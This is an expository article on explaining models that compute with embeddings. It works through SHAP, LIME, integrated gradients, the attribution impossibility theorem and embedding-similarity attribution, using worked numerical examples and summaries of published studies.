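# Explaining Models That Work on Embeddings: From Input Attributions to Directions, Sparse Features and Verbal Descriptions

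## What input explanations assume and what embeddings change

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output for a given input by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. The parts may be words of a text, patches of an image, or columns in a row of a table. But most current models first convert words or patches into embeddings, which are long lists of learned numbers, and compute with those. Scores for the individual numbers are hard to interpret because a single number usually means nothing to a person, and scores for the original words may miss what the model did with them.

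### Scoring the columns of a loan application

Take an invented lender whose model rates applicants from three named columns:

score = 2 + 0.04 × income (in thousands of dollars) − 3 × debt ratio − 0.5 × missed payments

One applicant earns 50, has a debt ratio of 0.6 and has missed two payments, so her score is 1.2. The average applicant scores 2.95. In a linear model like this one, if the columns vary independently, a column's contribution is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*).

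| Column | Her value | Average | Contribution, measured from the average | Contribution, measured from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50 | 60 | −0.40 | +2.00 |
| Debt ratio | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.60 | −1.80 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.5 | −0.75 | −1.00 |

The contributions measured from the average add up to −1.75, the difference between her score and the average score. The last column of the table instead uses a row of zeros as the baseline (the reference input for the comparison), and the contribution of income changes sign. Both answers are correct, because her income is better than none and worse than most. Baselines can also mislead. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes a model with a gender column and a baseline of zero. Being male contributes nothing to a man's prediction if the column codes men as 0, but −10 if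 it codes men as 1, although the two models give identical predictions. The discrepancy disappears when the average is the baseline.

Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, extends this approach to nonlinear models. It uses the Shapley value from game theory, which Chen and colleagues explain with a company whose profit depends on who comes to work. An employee's share is the change in profit when she joins, averaged over every order in which the staff could arrive. SHAP treats columns as the employees and the model's output as the profit. Because d columns have 2^d subsets, software estimates the values by sampling when there are more than about twenty columns. It also has to fill in the columns missing from each subset, often with values from other applicants. When columns are correlated, this produces unrealistic combinations, such as a student's income with a surgeon's mortgage. *VRLLM* (2026),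 a paper on classifying table rows with language models, notes that such combinations can distort the scores.

LIME makes many altered copies of one input, runs the model on each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. Gradient methods, which need access to the model's internals, compute how fast the output changes when each input number changes slightly. Integrated gradients refines this by averaging these slopes along a path from the baseline to the input.

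These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six of them on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions and that users should report the ones they made.

Input explanations assume that each scored unit means something to the reader, though few people state this because it is so natural in a table. A loan officer who reads "missed payments, −0.75" knows what a missed payment is and can check whether the record is right. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) caught a bad text classifier because they knew what the scored words meant. The classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out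 data, yet LIME gave high scores to words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Anyone can see that this word has nothing to do with religion, but a score for coordinate 317 of a vector would not have revealed the problem.

### From tokens to vectors

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a number that identifies one row of a large table the model learned in training. This row is the token's embedding, so a text of N tokens becomes a grid of N rows and D columns. In one small research model, D is 1,280.

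Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass this grid through a stack of layers (*SliceGPT*, by Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024, gives a compact outline). Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. In the attention block, every token's vector takes in a weighted mix of information from other tokens. The feed-forward block processes each vector separately, multiplying it by a matrix, applying a simple nonlinear function, and multiplying the result by another matrix. The network adds each block's output to its input and rescales. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vectors into scores for the possible next tokens.

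The vector at the position of "bank" soon represents more than the word "bank". In "she sat on the river bank", the first layers can add information from "river", and later layers combine vectors that already contain information from other words. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. Systems that need one embedding for a whole text combine the final vectors, for example by averaging them.

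Training adjusts the numbers in the grid until the predictions are good, but no step assigns a topic to a column. Many different arrangements of the numbers predict equally well.

### Why a single coordinate has no fixed meaning

For example, the vectors a = (1, 0) and b = (0.6, 0.8) have a dot product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates, of 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Rotating both by 45 degrees turns a into (0.71, 0.71) and b into (−0.14, 0.99). Every coordinate has changed, but the dot product is still 0.6. This matters because networks apply weights to vectors, and compare vectors with each other, largely through dot products.

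Suppose a holds the weights of a tiny predictor and b is the embedding it receives. With a baseline of zero, the first coordinate contributes 0.6 to the output and the second contributes nothing. After the rotation, the contributions are −0.1 and 0.7. The output is the same, but the explanation now credits the second coordinate instead of the first. An average baseline solved the problem for the gender column, but it doesn't help here because a rotation mixes the coordinates instead of recoding one of them.

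The argument carries over to full-sized models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that applying any invertible linear transformation to a set of word embeddings, then undoing it in the weights that follow, gives an identical model with totally different coordinates. Ashkboos and colleagues prove a version for whole transformers. If the embedding table is rotated and every matrix that reads from or writes to the running vector is adjusted to match, the output stays the same for every text. The rescaling step does not interfere, because rotation doesn't change a vector's length. They use this to compress models by rotating the vectors so that most of the variation falls into some of the coordinates, then deleting the others. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters kept 99% of its performance on tasks it had no examples for when they removed up to 25% of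 its parameters this way.

People who study word embeddings therefore look for directions, such as the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman". If the embedding space is rotated, a direction rotates with it, so it does not depend on the choice of axes. Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a vector as a sum of a few learned directions, automate the search.

Some axes are still special, because many feed-forward blocks apply a function to each coordinate separately. One such function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU leaves (0.6, 0.8) unchanged but turns the rotated version, (−0.14, 0.99), into (0, 0.99), so rotating the vectors at this point would change what the network computes. The proof for whole transformers works only because the weights cancel the rotation before the nonlinearity and restore it afterwards, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning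 for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Elhage and colleagues call a set of axes singled out in this way a privileged basis and its coordinates neurons. Asking what one coordinate stands for makes sense in a privileged basis, but there is often no clear answer because many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

Training can favor certain axes even where the architecture does not. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined the running vector of a 200-million-parameter transformer, where theory predicts no special axes. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took on extreme values. The team ruled out the rescaling step as the cause, found strong evidence against rounding errors, and tentatively concluded that the cause was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which sets the size of its updates separately for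 each coordinate. Later work supports this explanation. The LessWrong post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes a 12-million-parameter model in which the effect disappeared when plain gradient descent on small batches replaced Adam. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of transformers that initially computed the same function and differed only by a rotation inside the attention heads. Under gradient descent the two remained indistinguishable, while under Adam they diverged at the first step and finished with attention weights 56% apart. These results concern the size of the values and the path of training, so they do not show that a coordinate with extreme values has a meaning a person could name.

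### Where embeddings get in the way

An embedding can be the input to a predictor, the output of a model, or an intermediate representation, and each case poses a different problem for explanation.

When embeddings are the input, a ready-made model usually turns text into vectors, and an ordinary classifier takes the coordinates as its columns. SHAP runs on such a classifier, but the columns it scores have no readable meaning. *The power of context* (2026) reports on a random forest (a large set of decision trees) that classifies near-synonyms in Modern Hindi from word vectors. Its SHAP chart lists numbered dimensions, none of which stands out; even the most important one moves the output only between −0.10 and +0.06. The paper infers that the predictive information is spread evenly over the embedding space and not concentrated in a few directions. That does not follow, because a single direction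 at an angle to the axes would also give every coordinate a small share. *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026) has a language model write named columns because the coordinates are unreadable. On data from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the column with the largest SHAP values rated how specific the main noun of a project's title was, which readers can understand well enough to dispute.

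Attribution methods split up one number, such as a loan score or the probability of a class, but an embedding model may not output one. An embedding model for search returns a vector with hundreds of entries and no label, and word scores for each entry would explain hundreds of quantities that users have not asked about. The similarity of two embeddings is a single number, but it depends on both texts. The survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) lists semantic search, text classification and retrieval for chatbots among the uses of embedding models, and suggests that some of these models' outputs may have to be justified, perhaps in court.

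The remaining place is the middle of the model, where activations connect readable input words to a readable answer. Suppose the lender replaces its table with a transformer that reads application letters. Word scores might show that "maternity leave" lowered an applicant's rating, but not whether the network had represented a drop in income or the applicant's sex, a difference that matters a good deal to a regulator. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, separate these questions by classifying methods according to what they connect: input to output, input to internal state, or one internal state to another. Attribution is in the first group. Probes, small models that predict a known property from an activation, are in the second. As *VRLLM* cautions, a successful probe proves that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. *Scaling Inherently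 Interpretable Language Models* (2026) traces the difficulty to training, which optimizes prediction without creating readable variables that the prediction has to pass through.

Calderon and Reichart analyzed about 2,000 papers on interpreting language-processing models and found that people who apply the models in other fields care less about internal components than developers do. These users favor SHAP and LIME, probably because the software is easy to use.

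### Readable stand-ins for the real input

SHAP and LIME can serve these users even when the model runs on embeddings, because the units they score need not be the numbers the model computes with. Ribeiro and colleagues make this distinction explicit. For the review "rude staff but good food", LIME sets up five on/off switches, one per word. It turns some of them off at random, rebuilds the shortened text, and lets the model embed and classify it as usual. The small linear model then relates the switches to the outputs, so the embedding never appears in the explanation. This approach also works for a classifier that takes embedding coordinates as inputs, provided that the original text is available and the embedding model can be rerun.

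In *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, Sokol and Flach (2024) study such stand-ins, which they call interpretable representations. They mainly argue that the choice of stand-in determines which question the explanation answers, yet most users accept the software's default. For example, switches for single words ignore word order. Tables often need no stand-in because their columns are already readable, as Sokol and Flach (2020) note in an earlier version of the work, *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*.

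Removing part of an input is harder for images than for text. A text classifier accepts a sentence with a word missing, but an image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so the software paints over the segment to be removed. Sokol and Flach tested this on a photograph that a model labeled "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability. When they covered all segments but one, each with its own average color, the probability was still 77%. When they used black instead, it fell to 9%. The average colors had left enough outlines for the model to recognize the dog, so scores based on them would understate the importance of the covered segments.

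Some behavior cannot be explained with a given stand-in. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole image, so no set of present or absent patches can express it. The choice of unit also matters for speech. Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification*, tested standard attribution methods on recordings while varying the type of input and the length of the stretches of sound that they scored or altered. The results were generally unreliable, except when they altered the recording one whole word at a time on tasks where the answer depended on the words.

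## A text classifier explained word by word

Sentiment classifiers, which decide whether a text is positive or negative, are a common test case for word scores. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, used versions of BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, three transformers pre-trained on large amounts of text and then tuned on film reviews. Such a classifier outputs one labeled number, the probability that the review is positive, which makes it easier to explain than an embedding model. LIME and SHAP would remove words and measure how the probability changes. Integrated gradients scores the coordinates of the word embeddings, so its user has to convert those scores into scores for words.

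### Integrated gradients step by step

Take the review "the movie was good!" Let x stand for its grid of embeddings, b for a baseline grid of the same shape, and f for the classifier's output. The baseline might consist of zeros, or of the embedding for padding, the filler token that brings short texts up to a fixed length. Coordinate j then gets the score

score_j = (x_j − b_j) × average of ∂f/∂x_j along the straight line from b to x

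Here ∂f/∂x_j is the slope of the output along coordinate j. Software divides the line into, say, 100 equal steps, computes the slopes at each step and averages them.

The slope at x alone would not be enough, because once a classifier's output is close to 0 or 1, small changes to the input hardly affect it. This is called saturation. Suppose the output is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), the usual formula for turning a raw score s into a probability, and "good" raises s from 0 to 6. The probability is now 0.998, but the slope is only 0.0025. Multiplying that slope by the distance of 6 gives the word an attribution of only 0.015. The average slope between 0 and 6 is 0.083, and multiplying it by 6 gives 0.498, which equals the full rise in probability from 0.5.

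The scores of all coordinates always add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness, so they explain only the difference from the baseline output. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) therefore recommends a baseline with an output close to zero, so that the scores add up to approximately the output itself. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), a test of explanation methods for text classifiers, combined two baselines with two step counts (100 and 1,000) and two outputs (the probability and the raw score), making eight versions of integrated gradients.

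### A path between words

A language model's token embeddings are isolated points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. A straight line from the padding embedding to the embedding of "good" starts and ends at a token, but the points in between almost never coincide with one. When every word in a sentence is halfway along its line, the classifier receives the average of each word's embedding and the padding embedding. It wasn't trained on such inputs, so its gradients there may have little to do with how it classifies real text.

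Sanyal and Ren measured this problem as the distance from each point on the path to the nearest real word. On SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the average was 0.34 for DistilBERT and 0.67 for RoBERTa. To build a path that stays closer to real words, they pick a neighboring word at each step, then shift any coordinate that would otherwise reverse direction between the input and the baseline. This cut the average distances to 0.23 and 0.44.

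The explanations mostly improved as well. When the team removed the 20% of words with the highest scores, DistilBERT's probability for its original answer fell by 0.31 with the new method and by 0.25 with ordinary integrated gradients. A larger drop suggests that the method found words the model was relying on. Sanyal and Ren report better results in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. In the ninth, RoBERTa on long reviews from the film site IMDB, the path also came closer to real words, but the drop shrank from 0.23 to 0.20, so staying near words is evidently not enough. Unlike a straight line, the new path also depends on how the axes are oriented, because the rule about reversals applies to each coordinate separately.

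*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) keeps the steps even by marking equally spaced points on the straight line, then looking for a word near each. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) objects that the usual method moves all the words at once, so the sentences in between may mean nothing, or something quite different from the original. Enguehard proposes moving one word at a time while the others stay fixed. The baseline is the mask token, which is used in training many language models as a placeholder for a hidden word.

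In this version, by completeness, the coordinate scores of one word add up to the output for the full sentence minus the output with that word masked. Running the classifier twice, once on the full sentence and once with the word masked, gives the same number without computing any slopes.

### Many coordinate scores, one word score

If an embedding has 768 coordinates, integrated gradients produces 768 scores per token, and the user has to combine them. The user can add them up, or treat them as a vector and take its length, the square root of the sum of squares.

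The choice can reverse an explanation. Suppose a classifier's output is a sum over words, where each word contributes the dot product of its embedding with the weights (1, −1), and the baseline is zero. Word A has the embedding (3, 2.9), so its coordinates score +3 and −2.9. Word B has the embedding (0.5, −0.5), so its coordinates score +0.5 each.

| | Sum | Length | Length after a 45-degree rotation |
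|---|---|---|---|
| Word A | 0.1 | 4.2 | 0.1 |
| Word B | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

B matters ten times as much as A if we compare the sums, but A matters about six times as much as B if we compare the lengths. The sum is the right measure for the question most readers have in mind, because replacing A with the baseline changes the output by 0.1 and replacing B changes it by 1.

The length is flawed because it depends on the choice of axes, as the last column shows. Rotating the weights to (1.41, 0) and A's embedding to (0.07, 4.17) changes no output, but A's coordinate scores become 0.1 and 0. The large opposing scores came from the axes, not from anything the classifier does. The sum stays the same under rotation because it is a dot product. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* uses this dot product, which is the sensible default.

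Opposing effects can still cancel out when they are summed into one word score. In a hotel review, "cheap" might raise the rating for price and lower it for quality, leaving a score near zero. Detecting this requires knowing which directions in the embedding space represent price and quality, and the word score doesn't identify them.

### The impossibility theorem

Completeness is part of the appeal of both integrated gradients and SHAP. Sarpong and Commey set out the formal case for SHAP using three conditions. The scores must add up to the output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every combination of features. Once the user has decided what the model outputs when features are missing, only Shapley values meet all three conditions.

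*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) showed that such guarantees do not help with some of the questions people want an explanation to answer. For example, a rejected borrower wants to know whether a higher income would raise her score, and a hospital wants to know whether its model reacts to a watermark on an X-ray. Both questions are about how the output changes when one feature changes and the rest stay the same.

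The theorem covers every method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

The team treats reading an explanation as a hypothesis test. The user must choose between two candidate behaviors, for example "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income", from the scores alone. Specificity is the probability of choosing the first behavior when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of choosing the second when it is true. A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both. Someone who always picks the second behavior has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. In each case the two add up to 1, and by the theorem, no test based on a complete and linear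 attribution can guarantee a higher total.

A model whose only input is income shows why. Completeness requires the score to equal the model's output at the applicant's income minus its average output over the baseline, so the slope at her income doesn't affect the score. Suppose two models both output 0.5 for her, but one's output rises with income at that point and the other's falls. We can bend each curve far from her income until its average over the baseline is also 0.5. Both models then give income a score of 0, so we can't tell them apart by that score. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. The argument requires a baseline that includes values outside the neighborhood in question and a class of models flexible enough to bend this way, which ordinary neural networks are.

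The theorem's specificity and sensitivity are for the least favorable model in the class. SHAP may still describe a particular classifier well, but the theorem rules out knowing this from the scores alone. Misleading scores are not limited to contrived curves, which training on real data might never produce. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that even in a family of very simple curves, a·xⁿ − x with a drawn at random, the score and the slope have opposite signs at least a quarter of the time, for suitable baselines.

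They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For each of 20 test examples, they varied one feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution scores predicted how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, probably because the questions were local and the models were fairly simple there. Every method was near chance on images. None of the datasets contained text.

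They propose changing the feature, running the model and checking how the output changes. For a single feature, and a model whose output can change no faster than its input, their formula implies that five random queries have a 92% chance of detecting an output change of 1% within an input change of 5%. For ten features together, they estimate that a 90% chance requires roughly 20,000 queries. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this method works only for someone who has a specific question.

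### Two words that cancel

The proof applies to continuous inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues say that it extends to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, but a word in a review has only two, present or deleted. Embeddings are continuous, so the theorem does cover small changes to their coordinates, but those changes don't correspond to any edit of the text. A reader wants to know what would happen without the word, and we can show that separately with a small example.

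Suppose a classifier flags complaints by looking for two words, "not" and "bad". Either word alone suggests a complaint, but "not bad" does not.

| Words present | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "not" only | 1 |
| "bad" only | 1 |
| Both | 0 |

Suppose a review contains both "not" and "bad", and the baseline is the same review with neither word. If "not" is added first, it changes the output from 0 to 1, a contribution of +1. If it is added second, it changes the output from 1 to 0, a contribution of −1. These contributions average to 0, and the same holds for "bad", so both words have a Shapley value of 0, even though deleting either one changes the output from 0 to 1. A classifier that always output 0 would get the same explanation.

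Other complete methods also give both words a score of 0 if they treat interchangeable words alike, because the two scores must be equal and add up to 0 − 0. Integrated gradients, for example, gives 0 for each word when applied to the smooth formula p + q − 2pq, where p and q are 1 for a word that is present and 0 otherwise. The plain slope at the actual review is −1 for each word, which correctly indicates that removing either one raises the output. This fits the finding that simpler local methods sometimes beat complete ones.

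*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists as a defining property of Shapley values that a feature which never changes the prediction scores zero. But a feature that scores at or near zero can still change the prediction, as the example of "not" and "bad" shows. People readily assume that it can't, and Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. A criterion, like a word, can be kept or dropped, so the same example shows that the study's inference is invalid, though its conclusion may still be true. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, also warns that importance scores can be misleading under certain model structures.

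Four runs of the classifier would show the whole pattern. For a review of 20 words, 20 runs cover every single deletion and another 190 cover every pair, which is practical. Covering all combinations would take about a million runs. Deletion also has a weakness, because a review with missing words may be as unlike the classifier's training data as a point between two word embeddings.

### Scores on texts with nothing to find

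Another way to check an attribution method is to apply it where no token deserves a high score. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained classifiers on 8,000 random sequences of 20 commas and periods, each with a random label. There was nothing to learn, and the classifiers performed at chance level. The researchers then recorded which token each of six attribution methods ranked highest in 1,000 new sequences, and repeated this for ten training runs each of BERT and the newer ModernBERT.

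Without bias, the top-ranked token should fall equally often on each of the 20 positions, and equally often on commas and periods. The table shows the distance from that even spread, on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (maximum bias).

| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Comma or period, BERT | Comma or period, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| LIME | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
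| Gradient | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Gradient × input | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The plain gradient strongly favored certain positions, and on ModernBERT it selected the start of the sequence far too often. Integrated gradients spread its selections more evenly across positions but favored periods over commas on ModernBERT. A statistical test ruled out random noise as the explanation.

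It is harder to tell whether this bias comes from the classifier or the explanation method. A classifier trained on random labels may still react more to the first token than to the tenth, in which case a method that highlights the first token is correct. But the methods also disagree about the same trained network, and the network alone cannot explain that. Kamp and colleagues found that the methods that differed most from the others also tended to be the most biased, so an outlier is worth checking.

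The biases were much smaller on a task with a real signal. The team trained the same two models to detect statements about cause and effect, using three-sentence texts in all six possible orders. Both models had F1 scores above 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Every sentence appeared equally often in each position, so the top-ranked word should have too. The scores for BERT leaned slightly toward the last sentence, while ModernBERT's distances for texts without causal statements were only 0.01 to 0.03. For BERT, LIME mostly picked out causal verbs such as "produce" and "increases". For ModernBERT, integrated gradients picked out a mixture of causal verbs, punctuation and topic words. This suggests that position bias is mainly a danger when a text gives the model little useful evidence.

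Two common measures of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, did not detect the problem. They compare the model's output before and after removing either the top-ranked words or all the other words. On the random data, both measures were close to zero for every method, including the plain gradient, which was heavily biased.

Retraining can also change which feature ranks highest. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) covers features that are correlated and equally useful. For every model that relies more on one, an equally accurate model relies more on the other, so their ranking depends on chance in training. In a simulation with two such features, two versions of SHAP reversed the order about half the time. Unlike in the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, the scores here may describe each trained model correctly and still be a poor guide to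 the data.

### Flat regions and a proposed repair

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) argues that gradient methods miss influence wherever the output is locally flat. Its example is a model that adds two inputs, subtracts 2, and replaces negative results with 0. At the input (0, 0), the output and both slopes are 0. Integrated gradients with the baseline (−1, −1) also gives 0, because the whole path lies in the flat region. But raising the first input to 2.1 raises the output to 0.1, so the first input matters.

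The example is correct, but it is less damaging to integrated gradients than it looks. The method explains the difference between the output at the baseline and the output at the input. Here the two outputs are the same, so 0 is the right answer. What happens at 2.1 is a different kind of question, which Bilodeau and colleagues would settle by running the model.

HETA scores a token by multiplying two quantities. The first measures how much information can flow from the token, through the attention blocks, to the position where the model makes its prediction. The second is the average of the output's curvature at the token's embedding and the change in the model's predictions when the token is masked. Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes, and the Hessian is the table of all such rates. Curvature helps at the bottom of a valley, where the slope is zero but the output rises on both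 sides.

In the team's example, however, the curvature at (0, 0) is also zero. The smooth version of the function, log(1 + e^z), has nearly the same problem, since its slope and curvature at z = −10 are both about 0.000045. Of the three ingredients, only masking can detect influence beyond a flat region like this one, and it does so by querying the model directly.

Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on four language models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. One faithfulness measure records how the predictions shift when the input is perturbed according to the scores. On this measure, HETA reached 10.3 for GPT-J on a test of long-range word relations, while the best of nine other methods reached 2.05. For another test, they built 2,000 paragraphs, each joining an irrelevant piece of a story to a passage that answers a science question. The measure here is the share of the total score that falls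 on the relevant words minus the share that falls on the story. It cannot exceed 1, but the paper reports values between 4.25 and 5.10 for HETA. Those figures must be on some other scale, and readers can learn little from them about how HETA divides its scores between the two passages.

### Finding the mistakes of language models

The strongest recent evidence for input scores comes from Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*. They collected 926 wrong answers by small Qwen3 language models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on four benchmarks: IFEval for following instructions, GAIA2 for long tasks with software tools, EvalPlus for programming and MATH for mathematics. In each answer, they looked for the first wrong token and for a better token that would have led toward a correct answer. They then explained the model's raw score for the wrong token minus its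 raw score for the better one. This let them ask why the model wrote, for example, a comma instead of "and", which is more precise than asking why it wrote what it did.

The method, AttnLRP, starts from that difference and works backward through the layers to the input, dividing the difference among the vectors at each layer. The team then added up the coordinate scores of each token, as in the example of words A and B. AttnLRP does not strictly preserve the total along the way, so it is not complete in the sense of the impossibility theorem, which therefore does not directly apply to it.

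One prompt asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without any commas. The smallest model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma. The word "commas" in the instruction should have counted heavily against that token, but its score showed no such effect. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the word's score clearly showed this effect. On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, input scores alone were enough to identify the fault in most cases. The most common pattern, as in this example, was that a relevant word had too little influence.

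Tan and colleagues also checked the scores by masking tokens in 60 failures, one at a time from the highest-ranked down. The model abandoned its wrong output token after 1.7 maskings on average, compared with 3.7 when tokens were ranked by plain gradient scores. This confirms that the highlighted words affect the output, which a heat map alone cannot do, though the test does not require the model to switch to the right token.

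These results are limited to failures with a clear wrong token and a clear repair, which were about a fifth of the cases on three of the benchmarks and two fifths on MATH. They also depend on human judgment of whether a heat map revealed the fault. Before discussing their criteria, two annotators agreed on 71% of the IFEval cases but only about half of those from MATH and EvalPlus. Agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88% after the discussion.

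The input scores did not help explain 23 of 57 failures from IFEval, EvalPlus and MATH. One prompt contained an instruction to repeat a request and then give a name in double angle brackets. The model repeated the request but then wrote "First" where the brackets should have begun. The scores showed that the instruction about brackets counted against "First", but not enough to prevent it. The team had to trace contributions from layer to layer to find that the brackets were briefly ahead before later layers reversed the order. Such tracing is difficult because a vector deep in the network may represent much more than the word at its position.

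On MATH, a substantial share of the failures remained unexplained even then. One model, approximating 1.0175 to the 20th power, wrote 1.4 and then the digit 0 instead of 1. The error lies in how the model computed the power, and no word in the prompt accounts for it.

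## Explaining an embedding, or the similarity of two, from the inputs

An embedding model has no labeled output to attribute to the input words. One option is to treat each coordinate as a separate output. *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations* (Bertolini, Clevert and Montanari, 2022) computes a heat map for each coordinate of an image embedding, then merges the hundreds of maps into one. Averaging them can hide an effect, because a patch with slopes of −1, 1, 0 and 0 on four coordinates gets the same average as a patch with no effect. Averaging absolute values prevents this but tends to highlight most of the image, so the paper also proposes using the variance of the slopes. All three merged maps depend on the choice of axes.

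### One number in place of a vector

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, replace the vector with a single number that does not depend on the axes. Let f be the encoder, x the input to explain and x′ any altered version of it. They define

g(x′) = f(x) · f(x′)

Here f(x) stays fixed, so g measures how far the embedding of the altered input extends in the original direction. An ordinary attribution method then scores the features of x by their effect on g. The method has to be linear, meaning that its scores for a sum of functions are the sums of its scores for each function. SHAP and integrated gradients are both linear. Linearity makes the result equal the sum of the hundreds of coordinate maps, each weighted by its coordinate's value in f(x), but the software computes only one map.

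If the attribution method is complete, its scores add up to g(x) minus a constant. Since g(x) is the dot product of f(x) with itself, this gives

sum of scores = ‖f(x)‖² − constant

where ‖f(x)‖ is the length of the embedding and the constant is the average of g over the baseline.

A toy encoder that adds up word vectors shows what the scores mean. Suppose a text has three words with the vectors (2, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 1), so its embedding is (2, 2). With a baseline of zero, each word's score is the dot product of its vector with (2, 2). The scores are 6, 2 and 0, which add up to the embedding's squared length, 8. But the word with a score of 0 does affect the embedding, which would be (3, 1) without it. Removing the word turns the embedding by 27 degrees and makes it longer, and these changes cancel out in the dot product with (2, 2), which stays at 8.

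RELAX, an earlier method, would detect the change in direction because it uses cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors. In the example, cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.89 when the third word is removed. *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes RELAX and the label-free method as two versions of the same idea, since both identify features whose removal turns the embedding away from its original direction. RELAX hides random parts of an image and assigns importance to the parts that were visible when the similarity stayed high. Plain gradients would not work here because an input's cosine similarity to itself is already at its maximum of 1, so the slope is zero for every feature. The same happens with the dot product if the encoder scales its embeddings to length 1, as many do.

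Crabbé and van der Schaar tested their method on encoders for handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and small photographs. Masking the highest-scoring pixels or time steps moved the embedding much farther than masking random ones, and integrated gradients did best on all three datasets. They also compared four encoders of the same digits, trained respectively to remove noise, reconstruct the image, fill in missing parts and name the digit. The heat maps of different encoders correlated at only 0.31 to 0.44, so which pixels are important depends a good deal on what the encoder learned to do.

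### Resemblance to a chosen set

A label-free score explains why an input's embedding is where it is, which few users want to know. A radiologist is more likely to ask what makes an X-ray look abnormal. Lin and colleagues let the user pose such questions with two sets of examples, a corpus and a foil. The number they attribute is

average cosine similarity of x′ to the corpus − average cosine similarity of x′ to the foil

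This equals the dot product of x′'s embedding, scaled to length 1, with a fixed vector, which is the average of the scaled corpus embeddings minus the average of the scaled foil embeddings. In effect, the user picks a direction in the embedding space by giving examples of its two ends.

Features shared by the corpus and the foil cancel out of that direction, so the explanation depends on the foil. If the corpus consists of zebras, a foil of horses should direct attention to the stripes, while a foil of tigers should direct it to the head and hooves. A foil of random images should direct it to whatever makes this picture look like a zebra rather than like pictures in general.

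One test used 50 bone and joint X-rays and a classifier that labels them normal or abnormal. For each X-ray explained, the corpus was 100 X-rays from the other class, and the foil was a random sample of 1,500. The test either added pixels to a blurred copy of the X-ray or blurred them in the original, starting with the highest-scoring pixels. The table gives the classifier's average probability for the corpus class as pixels are added or blurred. All the pixel scores were computed with random masks.

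| Number explained | Adding pixels (higher is better) | Blurring pixels (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the X-ray itself (RELAX) | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Similarity to the corpus | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Similarity to the corpus minus the foil | 0.59 | 0.18 |
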